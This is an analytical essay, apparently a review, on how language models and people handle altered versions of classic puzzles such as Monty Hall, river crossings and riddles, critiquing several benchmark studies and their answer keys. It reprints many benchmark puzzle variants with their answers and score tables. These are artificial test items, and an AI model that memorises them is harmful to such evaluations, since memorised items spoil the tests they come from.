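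Mukhopadhyay and colleagues aimed for this kind of alteration, with the same reasoning and a different result. One of their puzzles has an ant on each corner of a triangle. In the original, each ant picks a direction at random and walks along the edge. The ants avoid a collision only if all three go the same way round, which happens in 2 of the 8 possible combinations, so the chance of a collision is 3/4. In the altered version all of them pick the clockwise direction, and the chance is 0. But this makes the puzzle trivial as well, so the kinds of alteration overlap. (The altered version also keeps the word "randomly", which makes it rather confusing.)

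### The Monty Hall family

The Monty Hall problem is easy to alter because its answer depends on exactly what the game show host does. A car is behind one of three doors, and a goat is behind each of the others. The player picks door 1. The host, who knows where the car is, opens another door to show a goat and lets the player switch to the remaining closed door.

The standard solution assumes that the car is equally likely to be behind each door, and that the host always opens a door the player didn't pick, always reveals a goat and always offers the switch. If he can choose between two goats, he chooses at random. Suppose the player picks door 1. If the car is there, switching loses. If the car is behind door 2, the host has to open door 3, and if it is behind door 3, he has to open door 2. Switching wins in both of these cases, so it wins two times out of three.

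The table works through the altered versions in the same way. Each door column shows which choice wins if the car is behind that door. In the version with two cars, it shows which choice wins if the donkey is behind that door. When the host opens the player's own door, the player has to pick again and picks door 3.

| Version | Door 1 | Door 2 | Door 3 | Chance of winning by staying | Chance of winning by switching |
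|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Stay | Switch | Switch | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| No door opened | Stay | Switch | Neither | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Host opens the player's own door | Ruled out | Switch | Stay | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Two cars and a donkey | Switch | Stay | Stay | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| Car known to be behind door 1 | Stay | Ruled out | Ruled out | 1 | 0 |

In every version, the familiar answer is to switch, usually with the explanation that this wins two times out of three.

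In the version Williams and Huckle got from GPT-4 Turbo, the host opens no door, and the prizes are a gold bar and rotten vegetables instead of a car and goats. The player picks door 1, and the host asks whether the player would like door 2 instead. The player has learned nothing about any of the doors, so switching gives no advantage, assuming the offer itself isn't a hint. (A host who made the offer only to players who had picked the gold would be giving them a reason to stay.) The reader has to notice that the sentence in which the host opens a door is missing, because no particular word in the prompt rules out the familiar answer.

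In cpldcpu's prompt about the player's own door, the player picks door 1 and the host opens door 1 to reveal a goat. The player then picks door 3, and the host offers door 2. As in the original puzzle, the host knows what is behind the doors. In the original, he uses that knowledge to avoid the car when he opens one of the two doors the player didn't pick, so the door he leaves closed becomes more likely to hide it. Here he "opens Door #1", the player's own door, which shows that the car isn't there but doesn't favour either of the others, so switching from door 3 to door 2 doesn't improve the player's chances.

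When the prizes are two cars and a donkey, the host opens one of the other doors to reveal a car and then offers the switch. The player's first choice has a car behind it two times out of three. In those cases the host has to reveal the other car, so the door he leaves closed hides the donkey. The player should therefore stay, because switching, the familiar advice, gets the donkey two times out of three. The detail that makes switching wrong comes at the beginning, where the prompt describes the prizes, and the rest sounds like the original puzzle.

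This solution again depends on the host revealing a car on purpose, which the prompt doesn't say. If he opened one of the other doors at random and happened to reveal a car, staying and switching would each win half the time. The original puzzle needs the same kind of assumption, and people who pose it often leave it out too.

cpldcpu includes the two-car version in another guise. A rabbit has to choose among three holes, one with a fox inside and two with carrots. After it picks one, God reveals carrots in one of the others and lets the rabbit switch. The fox is in the chosen hole one time in three and in the other closed hole two times in three, so the rabbit should stay where it is.

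Some alterations leave no probability to work out. If the prompt puts the car behind door 1, which the player has already picked, the player should stay, because switching would lose the car. Similarly, in one of cpldcpu's prompts, the player picks all three doors, and the host then opens door 2 to show a goat and asks whether the player would like to change. The player already has the door with the car, so changing can't help.

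Most people who meet the original puzzle for the first time think that switching makes no difference, which is wrong there but right when the host opens no door or opens the player's own. Someone who has never heard of the puzzle can therefore get those two versions right with the same intuition, so a correct human answer to either doesn't necessarily show that the person overrode a habitual answer. The two-car version is better in this respect, because neither "switch" nor "it makes no difference" is correct.

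### River crossings

In the original river crossing, the farmer can leave the wolf with the cabbage, but he can't leave the goat with either of them. The goat therefore has to go first, and at one point it has to come back:

1. Take the goat across.
2. Return alone.
3. Take the wolf across.
4. Bring the goat back.
5. Take the cabbage across.
6. Return alone.
7. Take the goat across.

Swapping the wolf and the cabbage in this solution also works and still takes seven trips. The alterations mostly make the return trips unnecessary.

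cpldcpu's "Easy river crossing" keeps the wolf, the goat, the cabbage and all the restrictions. Only the question at the end is different, since it asks how the farmer can get the goat across without its being eaten. He takes the goat across, which is one trip, and the wolf and the cabbage can stay behind. The familiar answer is the seven-trip solution, and what rules it out is that the question mentions only the goat.

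"Rules out" is a little strong here. The seven-trip solution does get the goat across alive, so it is needlessly long but not really false. It resembles the long method on Luchins's critical problems, which worked but wasted effort. For a test more like his extinction problem, where the practised method fails, the tester has to ask a question to which the long solution is clearly a wrong answer.

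Some altered river-crossing puzzles ask for the smallest number of crossings. In one reported in The Decoder's *LLMs give ridiculous answers to a simple river crossing puzzle*, a farmer has two chickens and a boat with room for one person and two animals. The right answer is one crossing. The Decoder also describes a version that says the farmer doesn't need to cross the river at all, so the right answer is zero.

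cpldcpu simplified the puzzle further to leave less room for misunderstanding. A man and a sheep want to cross a river, and the boat has space for one human and one animal. They get in and cross together. There is no wolf or cabbage in the prompt and nothing left on the bank to fetch, so a solution with return trips has no basis in the text. The boat is no bigger than in the original, but the man has only a sheep to take with him, and that is what rules out the familiar answer.

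Williams and Huckle keep all three passengers but give the boat three secure, separate compartments and omit the usual rule that the farmer can take only one item at a time. These changes rule out the familiar answer. The farmer puts the wolf, the goat and the cabbage in separate compartments and rows across once. The prompt still includes the warning about what would happen if the wolf and the goat, or the goat and the cabbage, were alone on a shore, but he never has to leave any of them there.

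In another of cpldcpu's prompts, the farmer stands by the river with the same three companions and wants to feed the goat, which loves cabbage. He can give it the cabbage. The familiar solution is mainly about keeping the goat and the cabbage apart, and this prompt doesn't ask anyone to cross the river.

An altered crossing can also take as many trips as the original. In cpldcpu's version based on the video game *Doom*, the hero has to teleport a pet bunny, a pet monster and a scientist to another moon, one at a time. The bunny would eat the monster if left alone with it, and the monster would eat the scientist. The solution takes seven trips, and the monster has to go first, as the goat does in the original, because it can't stay with either of the others. A model that puts the bunny in the goat's place, perhaps because bunnies are usually the ones in danger, would leave the scientist alone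 with the monster.

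## How models and people answer altered puzzles

In 2025, Mukhopadhyay and colleagues tested eleven models on 25 original puzzles and 149 altered versions. The best came close to solving all the originals, but none got more than 60% of the altered versions right. Six were commercial models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, and the other five were open models, which anyone can download and run.

| Model | Altered puzzles solved, out of 149 | Percentage |
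|---|---|---|
| o3 | 89 | 60% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87 | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 81 | 54% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B (open) | 74 | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 72 | 48% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 69 | 46% |
| Phi 4 (open) | 48 | 32% |
| Llama 3.1 (open) | 46 | 31% |
| GPT-4o | 44 | 30% |
| InternLM (open) | 40 | 27% |
| Mistral 7B (open) | 33 | 22% |

The commercial models date from October 2024 to May 2025, and much stronger ones have replaced them since.

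Small differences in the table mean little. Even if the 149 puzzles were independent, a score near 60% would have a standard error of about 4 points, and the real uncertainty is larger because they are all variations on the same 25 puzzles. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, solved 37 puzzles that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had missed but missed 25 that the older model had solved, for a net gain of 12.

Qwen is a small model, so it is surprising that it solved 30 more puzzles than GPT-4o. People graded the commercial models' answers and an automatic grader graded the open models', but this difference in grading probably doesn't explain the gap. The automatic grader agreed with people on about 96% of the commercial models' answers, and a 4% error rate would affect only about six of 149 answers.

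### How the models went wrong

On the altered ant puzzle, where the chance of a collision is 0, models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all gave the original answer of 3/4. One model wrote that it was interpreting "randomly pick the clockwise direction" as "randomly pick a direction". It had evidently detected the changed words and then replaced them with the original ones. Its guess about what the puzzle's author meant isn't absurd, because the altered phrase is so odd.

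In another variation, a man sentenced to death has to pick one of three rooms. Armed shooters are waiting in one, and lions that haven't eaten for three days are in another. The puzzle describes the remaining room, rather oddly, as full of "fireplace of raging fires". The familiar answer, as in the riddle about three doors, is the lions. All three models chose it and falsely claimed that three days without food would leave a lion dead or harmless. They may have started with the familiar answer and made up a reason to fit it, or they may have been wrong about lions. The intended answer is the room with the fires, apparently because they are in fireplaces, which a model could understandably miss.

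Some of the answer keys are doubtful in other ways. In one riddle, a man and his dog are on opposite banks of a river on a hot day, in heavy rain. The dog crosses without using the bridge or getting its fur wet. The usual solution is that the river is frozen, but the heat rules that out, and the key's answer is that the dog is bald. This is another trick, so the item doesn't test whether a model can stop looking for one. A model that answered that the dog wore a waterproof coat would also be marked wrong, because the graders accepted only answers with the same meaning as the key. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues reworded puzzles when a model found a valid answer they hadn't intended, but they evidently didn't catch every case.

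A model can also mix the original and altered versions of a puzzle. The description of cpldcpu's collection on Ecosyste.ms, a site that indexes open-source projects, mentions answers that alternate between conflicting lines of reasoning.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues classified errors in the open models' reasoning by type, such as an unsupported assumption or a failure to eliminate an option, but they had no category for repeating the original solution, so it is unclear how many wrong answers did that. o3's answers to the 60 puzzles it missed could include ordinary mistakes and reasonable answers that the key doesn't allow, as well as failures to override the familiar answer.

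The prompt that forbids "memorized solutions" helped a little. Among the open models, the gain ranged from 5 percentage points for Llama to 10 for InternLM, which rose from 27% to 37%. But the prompt also included instructions to read the problem twice, show every step and check the result, so forbidding memorized solutions may not account for the whole gain.

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues write in their abstract that models do significantly worse than humans on the altered puzzles, but the paper has no score for people solving the puzzles. Its "human" scores don't support the claim, because they come from three people who graded the models' answers. For example, o3's human-evaluated accuracy of 59.73% is the share of its answers that the graders accepted.

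### Riddles with the trick removed

Fascendini and colleagues tested people on the same 30 pairs of riddles they gave the models. In one pair, two fathers and two sons go fishing, catch three fish and get one each, because there are only three people: a grandfather, a father and a son. In the altered version they catch four fish. The familiar answer would leave one fish over, and the simple explanation is that there are four people.

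The researchers gave each of the 60 riddles to nine models ten times, using a separate request each time, and collected 5,400 answers. They also recruited 100 adults through Princeton University. Each person answered three original and three altered riddles in random order, on paper and without a time limit.

On average, the models did much better on the originals and the people did much better on the altered versions. The last column of the table shows how many of the 30 originals each model could complete almost word for word from the opening words, a measure of how well it had memorized them.

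| | Originals solved | Altered versions solved | Originals completed almost word for word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% | 43% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.8% | 57.4% | 10% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 73.5% | 50.7% | 3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 73.4% | 50.4% | 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.3% | 47.0% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3% | 46.1% | 27% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% | 30% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 78.0% | 39.3% | 30% |
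| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% | 43% |
| All nine models | 84.9% | 50.7% | – |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% | – |

The models' average is misleading because one model did much better than the rest. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 86% of the altered riddles, slightly more than the people did, while the other eight models averaged 46%. Claude Opus 4.6 was the best model on the originals and the worst on the altered versions. Fascendini and colleagues conclude that "current LLMs" lack the flexibility to choose the right kind of reasoning. Their results fit that description for most of the models, but hardly for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which did well on both versions despite scoring 10 points lower on the altered one.

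The scores also depend on which answers count. In one original puzzle, three girls share an umbrella and none gets wet. The intended answer is that it isn't raining, but Fascendini and colleagues also accepted "the umbrella is big." If only the intended answers count, the people's score on the originals falls from 50.5% to 36.7%, while their score on the altered versions hardly changes. The models and the people show the same pattern under either scoring rule.

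### Two kinds of habit

Fascendini and colleagues marked answers right or wrong and also classified each one as "inventive", meaning that it relied on a trick or an unusual reading, or "literal". Another language model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, classified the models' answers, and a person who checked 240 of them mostly agreed. The models adjusted to the altered puzzles, but much less than people did. The models' share of inventive answers fell from 82.7% on the originals to 49.7% on the altered versions, while people's fell from 63.3% to 11.6%.

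On the altered riddles, 90.8% of the models' wrong answers were inventive, compared with at most about 60% of people's. People got 19.5% of these riddles wrong and gave inventive answers to 11.6%, and the 60% figure assumes that all of those inventive answers were wrong. Fascendini and colleagues conclude that people's mistakes are less one-sided, but they compare the models' figure with people's wrong answers to the original riddles, 57.6% of which were literal. That comparison is less direct because the riddles differ, and four of the 30 originals have an intended answer that the key classifies as literal, such as a kitten for something that looks and acts like a cat but isn't one.

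An inventive answer may differ from the familiar one, though. The original echo riddle begins "I speak without a mouth and hear without ears." The altered version describes something that speaks with a mouth, hears with ears and has a body, and the answer is a person. A model that answers "an echo" has repeated the solution to the original. A model that gives a new trick answer may instead have a more general habit of treating anything that sounds like a riddle as a trick question. Both answers would count towards the 90.8%, but only the first requires the model to have memorized this particular riddle.

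### Whether memorizing the original does harm

To see how much the memorized riddle matters, Fascendini and colleagues gave each model the first 40% of the words of each original riddle and told it to continue word for word. They scored how closely the continuation matched the real text, from 0 to 1. They chose 40% after trying other cut-offs. With 20%, it was often unclear which riddle it was, and with 60%, the remaining text was mostly a stock question such as "How is that possible?", which a model can guess.

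All nine models completed the echo riddle almost perfectly, but there were other riddles that none of them could complete. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro completed the most, 13 out of 30 each.

Fascendini and colleagues then tested whether a model that remembered a riddle better was more likely to solve it, allowing for differences in models' overall ability and riddles' difficulty. For each one-standard-deviation rise in the match score, the odds of a right answer were multiplied by 1.43 for the original riddles (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 1.84) and by 0.76 for the altered versions (0.64 to 0.90). Knowing a riddle better therefore helped models solve the original but hurt them on the altered version, where the trick had been removed.

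An odds ratio of 1.43 would raise an 85% chance of solving an original puzzle to 89%, and an odds ratio of 0.76 would lower a 50% chance of solving an altered version to 43%.

Models failed more on altered riddles when they had memorized the originals. This is some of the best evidence that familiar answers interfere with altered puzzles, because there is no particular reason careless reading alone would cause this. But the effect of memorization is modest compared with the average drop of 34 points from originals to altered versions. Qwen completed only one riddle almost word for word and still scored 23 points lower on the altered versions. A general habit of looking for tricks may explain this. The memory test may also miss a lot, since a model can have learned that the answer is "an echo" without being able to recite the riddle, and Qwen closely paraphrased many of the riddles. An imperfect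 measure of memorization would make its effect look smaller than it is.

The result is also a correlation. Fascendini and colleagues didn't train a model on some riddles and withhold others, so something other than familiarity with the riddles could explain the result.

Memorizing the originals doesn't make failure inevitable. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 completed the same number of riddles from memory, but Gemini solved 86% of the altered versions and Opus solved 35%. Fascendini and colleagues estimate that Opus looked for a trick in 78% of its answers to altered riddles, compared with 3% for Gemini. If the originals influence both models about equally, most of the difference must come from how they process the rest of the prompt.

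### Two models that were probably thinking

A simpler explanation for Gemini's success may be that it was using a thinking mode by default. Fascendini and colleagues write that none of the nine models ran as a reasoning model, with a thinking mode switched on. But they turned this mode off only for Qwen, because its requests kept timing out, and left the other eight on their default settings.

The two Gemini Pro models think by default. According to Google's *Gemini 3 developer guide*, Gemini 3.1 Pro uses the "high" thinking level unless a developer chooses another, and it doesn't support the "minimal" level. Google's *Gemini thinking* lists Gemini 2.5 Pro as a model whose thinking developers cannot disable. So unless these settings were different when Fascendini and colleagues ran their tests, both models reasoned before they answered, and the prompt's request for one answer and a one-sentence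 explanation would have limited only the text the researchers saw.

The best score in the table therefore comes from a model that was probably thinking, while at least some of the other models were not. This makes the comparison between Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 much less fair, and the 50.7% average mixes scores obtained with and without thinking. Thinking can't fully explain the differences in scores, however, because Gemini 2.5 Pro solved only 47% of the altered riddles, fewer than Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen or Llama.

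### What the people had to override

A more basic problem with the human side of the comparison is that few participants seem to have known the riddles already. Fascendini and colleagues had decided in advance to exclude answers from people who knew a riddle, and this removed only 8 of 600 answers. If people reported this reliably, the remaining answers all came from people who had not met the riddle before. Participants scored about 50% on the originals, as one might expect if they had to work out the answers for themselves.

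Hardly anyone in the human group, then, had a memorized answer to override. A person who has never heard the riddle about the cowboy whose horse is called Sunday will naturally say that Monday comes after Sunday, without needing any self-control. The 80.5% result shows that the style of a riddle wasn't enough to make people look for tricks everywhere, but it doesn't measure how well they resist a familiar answer, which is what the altered versions test in models.

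Another difference was that each person saw a mixture of original and altered riddles, so after a few they could have noticed that not all of them had a trick. The models couldn't have noticed this, because they answered each riddle in a separate request.

People with a strong habit can fail in much the same way as the models. In the water-jar experiment by Crooks and McNeil, more than half of those who had used the long method 40 times failed the extinction problem. But a method just practised 40 times may have a stronger hold than a riddle heard years ago, so this result doesn't predict how people who know the riddles would do on altered versions.

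A better experiment would randomly assign half of the participants to learn the original riddles and their answers, and later give everyone the altered versions. The difference between the two groups would show how much knowing the originals lowers people's accuracy. Researchers could also compare people with models only on riddles that none of the models could complete, which would make the models' familiarity with the riddles closer to the people's.

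### More recent scores

Results from 2025 and early 2026 are a poor guide to what the strongest models can do at the end of 2026. In *BrainBench* (2026), a set of trick questions from March 2026, models averaged 51.7% on the "default assumption hijack" category. GPT-4o mini, the weakest, got 7%, while a version of Claude Opus with thinking got 87%. Newer models were not always better at resisting tricks. In the category for negations and exceptions, GPT-5.4 with thinking came last with 47%, and GPT-4o mini came first with 73%.

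SimpleBench scores track the leading models over a longer period. The benchmark has more than 200 multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, including some trick questions, but it isn't a collection of altered classics. SimpleBench's *Where Everyday Human Reasoning Still Surpasses Frontier Models* reports that people scored 83.7% and OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, 41.7%. By November 2025 the best score was 76.4%, from Gemini 3 Pro. In June 2026 Claude Fable reached 81.9%, according to a newsletter by Mikhail Doroshenko. By about September, Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 86.6% and GPT-6 Astra Pro 86.5%, according to Tabbit, a site that reproduces the leaderboard.

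The best models have therefore matched the human score and may have passed it. The human score comes from only nine people, who answered 25 questions each, so a lead of three points could easily be due to chance. They were native English speakers with at least high-school mathematics, and the test didn't establish whether they knew any famous puzzles that the questions resemble.

Each SimpleBench question has six options, so random guessing would get about 17% right. GPT-4o mini, at the bottom of the leaderboard, got 10.7%, so it was probably drawn to some of the wrong answers, as models are in Memo Trap.

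Recent models' scores on general puzzles can't substitute for a test that uses altered puzzles. In *PUZZLING-BENCH*, Sharma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested nine models on 255 puzzles from the website Puzzling Stack Exchange. GPT-6.1 Sol solved 74.8% and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 66.1%. These puzzles are unaltered, so a model that has memorized one gets credit for it, whereas the same memory would count against it on an altered version. To check for memorization, they included 56 puzzles posted after the training data of six of the nine models ended.

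A model could also answer altered puzzles correctly from memory if it trained on pages that contain them, as earlier models did with the originals. cpldcpu's collection has been public since May 2024, and Fascendini and colleagues printed all 30 of their altered riddles with the answers. High scores on an old set are therefore weaker evidence that a model can override a habit than the same scores on newly altered puzzles.

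## Other explanations for a familiar but wrong answer

A model that gives the seven-crossing solution to a river puzzle that needs only one crossing may have detected the change and failed to override the familiar answer. It may also have been unable to solve the altered puzzle, or have treated the change as a mistake and answered the question the user seemed to mean. Sometimes the answer key is wrong. A right answer is ambiguous too, because a model that treats every puzzle as altered will do well on a test containing only altered ones.

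### Whether the model can solve the altered puzzle

Most altered puzzles are easier than the originals, at least for people, but a model may still be unable to solve them. Malek and colleagues' retold versions, such as the one with football fans instead of chameleons, help to check whether it can.

All ten models did worse on the altered puzzles than on the originals across the full set of 97 pairs. OpenAI's o3 fell from 87.6% to 74.2%, and GPT-4o fell from 75.3% to 19.6%. These scores are from the paper's table, but its text gives smaller gaps. The next table covers the 64 puzzles that also have a retold version.

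| Model | Originals | Altered | Altered and retold |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 73% | 75% | 80% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 80% | 67% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 55% | 66% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67% | 55% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 67% | 53% | 70% |
| o1 | 77% | 50% | 59% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52% | 41% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 66% | 36% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 33% | 52% |

Every model did better on the retold versions. GPT-4o gained 19 points, so it could handle the logic of many puzzles it got wrong in their familiar wording. But o1 gained only 9 points, or about six puzzles, and still missed 41%. On average, the models missed 48% of the altered puzzles in their familiar wording and 11 points fewer when the puzzles were retold, so by this measure the familiar wording explains less than a quarter of the errors.

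Even that conclusion may be too strong, because Malek and colleagues selected the two sets of puzzles by opposite rules. The people who wrote the altered versions were told to check that large models still gave the original solution, and to try another change if they didn't. A model wrote the retold versions, and if it couldn't solve its own version, it had to write another. Selecting one set for failure and the other for success would produce a gap even if the wording made no difference.

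The gap could also be too small. A model may recognize the chameleon puzzle even when it is about football fans, and the famous solution can then interfere with the retold version as well. An equally easy puzzle that doesn't resemble a famous one would be a cleaner control.

The models' written solutions suggest that the original puzzles had more influence than the retold versions indicate. Malek and colleagues had people check the solutions for assumptions and steps that belonged to the original puzzle. o1 got 39 of the 97 altered puzzles wrong. In 22 of those, its solution was almost the same as the original puzzle's, and in 10 more it contained some material from the original. Inability to solve the altered puzzles wouldn't explain this on its own. It also wouldn't explain why Fascendini and colleagues found that models did worse on altered riddles whose originals they remembered better.

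One of o1's near-copies was its answer to the Linda problem. In the original, Linda is a politically active philosophy graduate, and the question is whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. Many people choose the second, which can't be more likely because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller. In the altered version, Linda's description includes that she is active in the feminist movement, and the question is whether she is more likely to be active in the movement or to be a bank teller. o1 explained the original fallacy at length and answered that she was a bank teller.

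Reusing material from the original puzzle doesn't always lead to a wrong answer. In the altered chameleon puzzle, o1 used the original's method of checking remainders after division by 3. The remainders no longer ruled out 47 maroon chameleons, so o1 concluded that this outcome was possible. The answer is right, but the argument is incomplete, because the absence of one obstacle doesn't prove that the outcome can be reached. The argument leaves out that the 15 purple and 15 yellow chameleons can meet in pairs and all turn maroon.

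A river-crossing puzzle with weights shows especially clearly that a model can have the necessary ability and still answer wrongly. In the original, four people and their supplies have to cross in a boat that carries 100 kg. In the altered version, the boat carries 300 kg. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did all the arithmetic this version requires. It added up the weights, got 290 kg and wrote that this was within the limit. But it then claimed that they couldn't all go at once "because the boat can only carry 300kg" and answered that it would take five crossings.

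### Mistaking the change for a misquotation

In another of these puzzles, there are two ducks in front of a chicken, two behind it and one to its left, so the answer is five ducks. The original has only ducks, and the answer is three. o1 answered three and explained that "the chicken" was a duck nicknamed "Chicken". It had evidently processed the changed word but reinterpreted it to fit the original puzzle.

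Many people make a related mistake when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. They answer "two", although they know that the ark was Noah's. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses this example to introduce "semantic illusions" in language models, which are wrong answers from a model that can answer an equivalent question correctly. The definition covers both a model that misses the wrong name and one that notices it and corrects the question, since both would answer "two".

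*Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* (2023) tested ChatGPT and Vicuna, an open model, on trivia questions in three versions. In one example, the original question asks which comic strip features Snoopy as a black and white dog, and the other versions change "dog" to "cat" or "mouse". The instructions told the models to answer the question or to say "wrong" if it contained an error. People notice the error more often with "mouse" than with "cat", which is closer in meaning to "dog". Altered puzzles seldom offer an option like "wrong", so a model that treats the change as a possible mistake has to answer either the question as written or the familiar version.

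*Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) introduces ReasoningTrap, a set of 164 altered problems for studying models that understand a condition and then disregard it. Eighty are variations on ten famous puzzles, and the other 84 are altered competition mathematics problems. For the mathematics set, GPT-4o mini proposed five changes to each of 220 problems, and 84 of the 1,100 results passed checks by a second model and then by a person with mathematical expertise.

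One puzzle is based on Fibonacci's rabbits, which breed every month once they are old enough, so the number of pairs goes 1, 1, 2, 3, 5 and so on. In the altered version, the first pair is "permanently infertile", so there is only ever one pair. A reasoning model rejected the literal meaning as trivial, concluded that the rabbits must be temporarily infertile, and calculated the usual sequence. In another case, the prompt included a statement that the puzzle was not the Tower of Hanoi (a puzzle about moving disks between pegs), and the model treated this as a typo.

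Jang and colleagues describe three kinds of failure. In "input distrust", the model assumes that the prompt contains a typo, a mistranslation or another error, as it did with the Tower of Hanoi. In "interpretation overload", it considers several readings of a plain condition and may switch between them. In "partial instruction attention", it follows only some of the instructions, usually the later or more noticeable ones. Only input distrust is clearly an attempt to correct a misquotation, although a model can also use a strained reading to turn the question back into the familiar one.

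They also compared reasoning models with ordinary ones. The fairest comparisons use models whose thinking can be switched on and off. This table shows how often four such models solved the altered puzzles.

| Model | Thinking off | Thinking on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 73% | 53% |
| Qwen3 32B | 68% | 37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66% | 66% |
| Qwen3 235B | 65% | 38% |

Thinking made three of the four models much worse and made no difference to Gemini. But the reasoning model QwQ solved 38% of the puzzles, compared with 30% for the ordinary model it came from. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

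Jang and colleagues' main measure is accuracy on only the answers that show the model understood the conditions, rather than on all answers. GPT-4o mini judged this understanding from the first 15 paragraphs of each answer. With thinking on, Qwen3 32B passed this check 96% of the time on the puzzles but solved only 37% of them. If the judge was right, the model nearly always understood the changed condition and then often abandoned it.

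The check is rather loose, however. The judge decided whether any part of the opening resembled any step of the correct solution, which doesn't show that the model understood the question. The check also treats ordinary and reasoning models differently, because fifteen paragraphs may be an ordinary model's whole answer but only the start of a reasoning model's. For ordinary models, passing could therefore depend partly on having reached the right answer, which would inflate their accuracy among the answers that passed.

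Jang and colleagues also compared each paragraph of reasoning with the solutions to the original and altered problems. Accuracy hardly changed until about 40% of the paragraphs were closer to the original's solution, and then it dropped sharply. When reasoning models answered wrongly, the share of such paragraphs tended to grow as the reasoning went on. That would fit a model that starts with the question as written and gradually shifts to the familiar one.

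If models fail because they suspect typos, telling them that there are none should help. Jang and colleagues tried three such hints on Qwen3 32B. The best one raised the model's accuracy from 30% to 43% on altered problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, and from 31% to 41% on altered problems from the MATH500 collection. Without a hint, the model solved 73% and 86% of the matching originals, respectively. Suspicion of typos may therefore explain some of the failures, but most of the gap between the altered and original problems remained even with the best hint.

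Treating an altered puzzle as a mistake and answering the original can be sensible. Suppose that for every person who deliberately asks the altered puzzle, 1,000 people ask the original, and one in 500 of those produces the altered wording by mistake. Two of every three people who use the altered wording then want the original answered. If only one in 100,000 makes that mistake, about 99% of the people who use the altered wording mean it, and answering the original is nearly always wrong.

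Whether a change looks like a typo depends heavily on the kind of change. Someone could easily type 15 chameleons instead of 13, or 300 kg instead of 100. A very easy question is also some evidence of a mistake, since people rarely ask for help with puzzles that have obvious answers. But someone is very unlikely to write "permanently infertile" by accident, let alone a sentence saying that the problem isn't the Tower of Hanoi. Even when a mistake is likely, a model can answer the question as written and mention the famous version. This is better than silently correcting the question, because the user may not realize that the model has answered a different one.

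A tester could investigate this by asking the model to restate the question it answered, including any difference from a version it knows. If the model restates the boat's 300 kg limit as 100 kg, it probably missed the change or replaced it without comment. If it gives 300 kg but says that it assumed a typo, it answered a corrected version of the question. If it gives 300 kg, accepts that the number is deliberate and still defends five crossings, a failure to override the familiar answer becomes more likely.

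Restating the question before answering may draw the model's attention to the changed detail and improve the answer. The tester could have the model restate the question before answering in some conversations and after answering in others. If answers improve only when the restatement comes first, that would suggest that the model often overlooks the change. Restatements are limited evidence, though, because a model can copy a number from the prompt without using it, and an explanation it writes afterwards may not describe how it reached its answer.

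### Faulty puzzles and answer keys

We learn little about a model from an answer marked wrong if the question has several good answers or the answer key is mistaken. Altered puzzles are especially prone to these flaws because only a few people may have checked them, whereas people have had years to find mistakes in the famous versions.

Sometimes the familiar answer still works. One riddle in the set by Fascendini and colleagues describes a number that is unchanged when you add it to itself and multiply the sum by 4. The answer is zero. In the altered version you divide by 2 instead, which works for any number, and "any number" is the only answer in the key. A model that says "zero" has probably recalled the original, but zero still has the property described. Memo Trap has a similar weakness, since a model that gives the familiar ending could be starting a longer sentence that ends in the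 required word.

A puzzle by Malek and colleagues has problems in both versions. In the original, a man in the dark has 21 blue socks, 15 black and 17 red, and must work out how many to take to be certain of a black pair. The printed answer is 38, but the first 38 socks could all be blue or red, so he needs 40. The altered version asks how many he must take "to have one sock for each foot", and the intended answer is 2. o1 answered 4, which guarantees two socks of the same colour. The puzzle doesn't quite ask for a matching pair, but many people who want a sock for each foot would want the socks to match.

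The mathematics problems in ReasoningTrap have more serious faults. Jang and colleagues print six of them as samples, and three have a wrong or impossible answer:

- One asks for every x other than 1 that satisfies (x² + 2x + 1) / (x² − 1) = 2. The key gives 3 and −1, but −1 makes the denominator zero, so only 3 is right.
- Another uses each number from 1 to 9 once. Six consecutive numbers form two products of three, and the solver has to divide the difference between the products by the product of the remaining three numbers. The key gives 1/36 as the smallest positive result. With the numbers 1 to 6, however, (2 × 3 × 5 − 1 × 4 × 6) / (7 × 8 × 9) = 6/504, or 1/84, which is smaller.
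- The third asks for the least value of a + b when the only limit on b is that it must be greater than 1. There is no least value, because b can always be a little closer to 1.

Six samples are too few to estimate how many of the 84 problems are faulty, but finding three faulty ones among them is enough to be concerning. The grading was by exact match, so a model that correctly rejected −1 would be marked wrong. This could penalize reasoning models for being careful, and it makes the mathematics scores weak evidence that reasoning causes rigidity. The comparison on the puzzles is more useful, although some of those are debatable too. In one, the solver already knows the position of a secret scroll and has to find it with the fewest inspections. The answer key gives one, but zero is also a reasonable answer.

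The best-known case of impossible test items comes from *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which tested reasoning models on four puzzles that could be made larger step by step. The impossible items were versions of a harder river-crossing puzzle, in which several actors and their agents have to cross a river and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. These aren't altered puzzles in the sense used here, but any test that changes the numbers in a puzzle could include impossible items by the same mistake.

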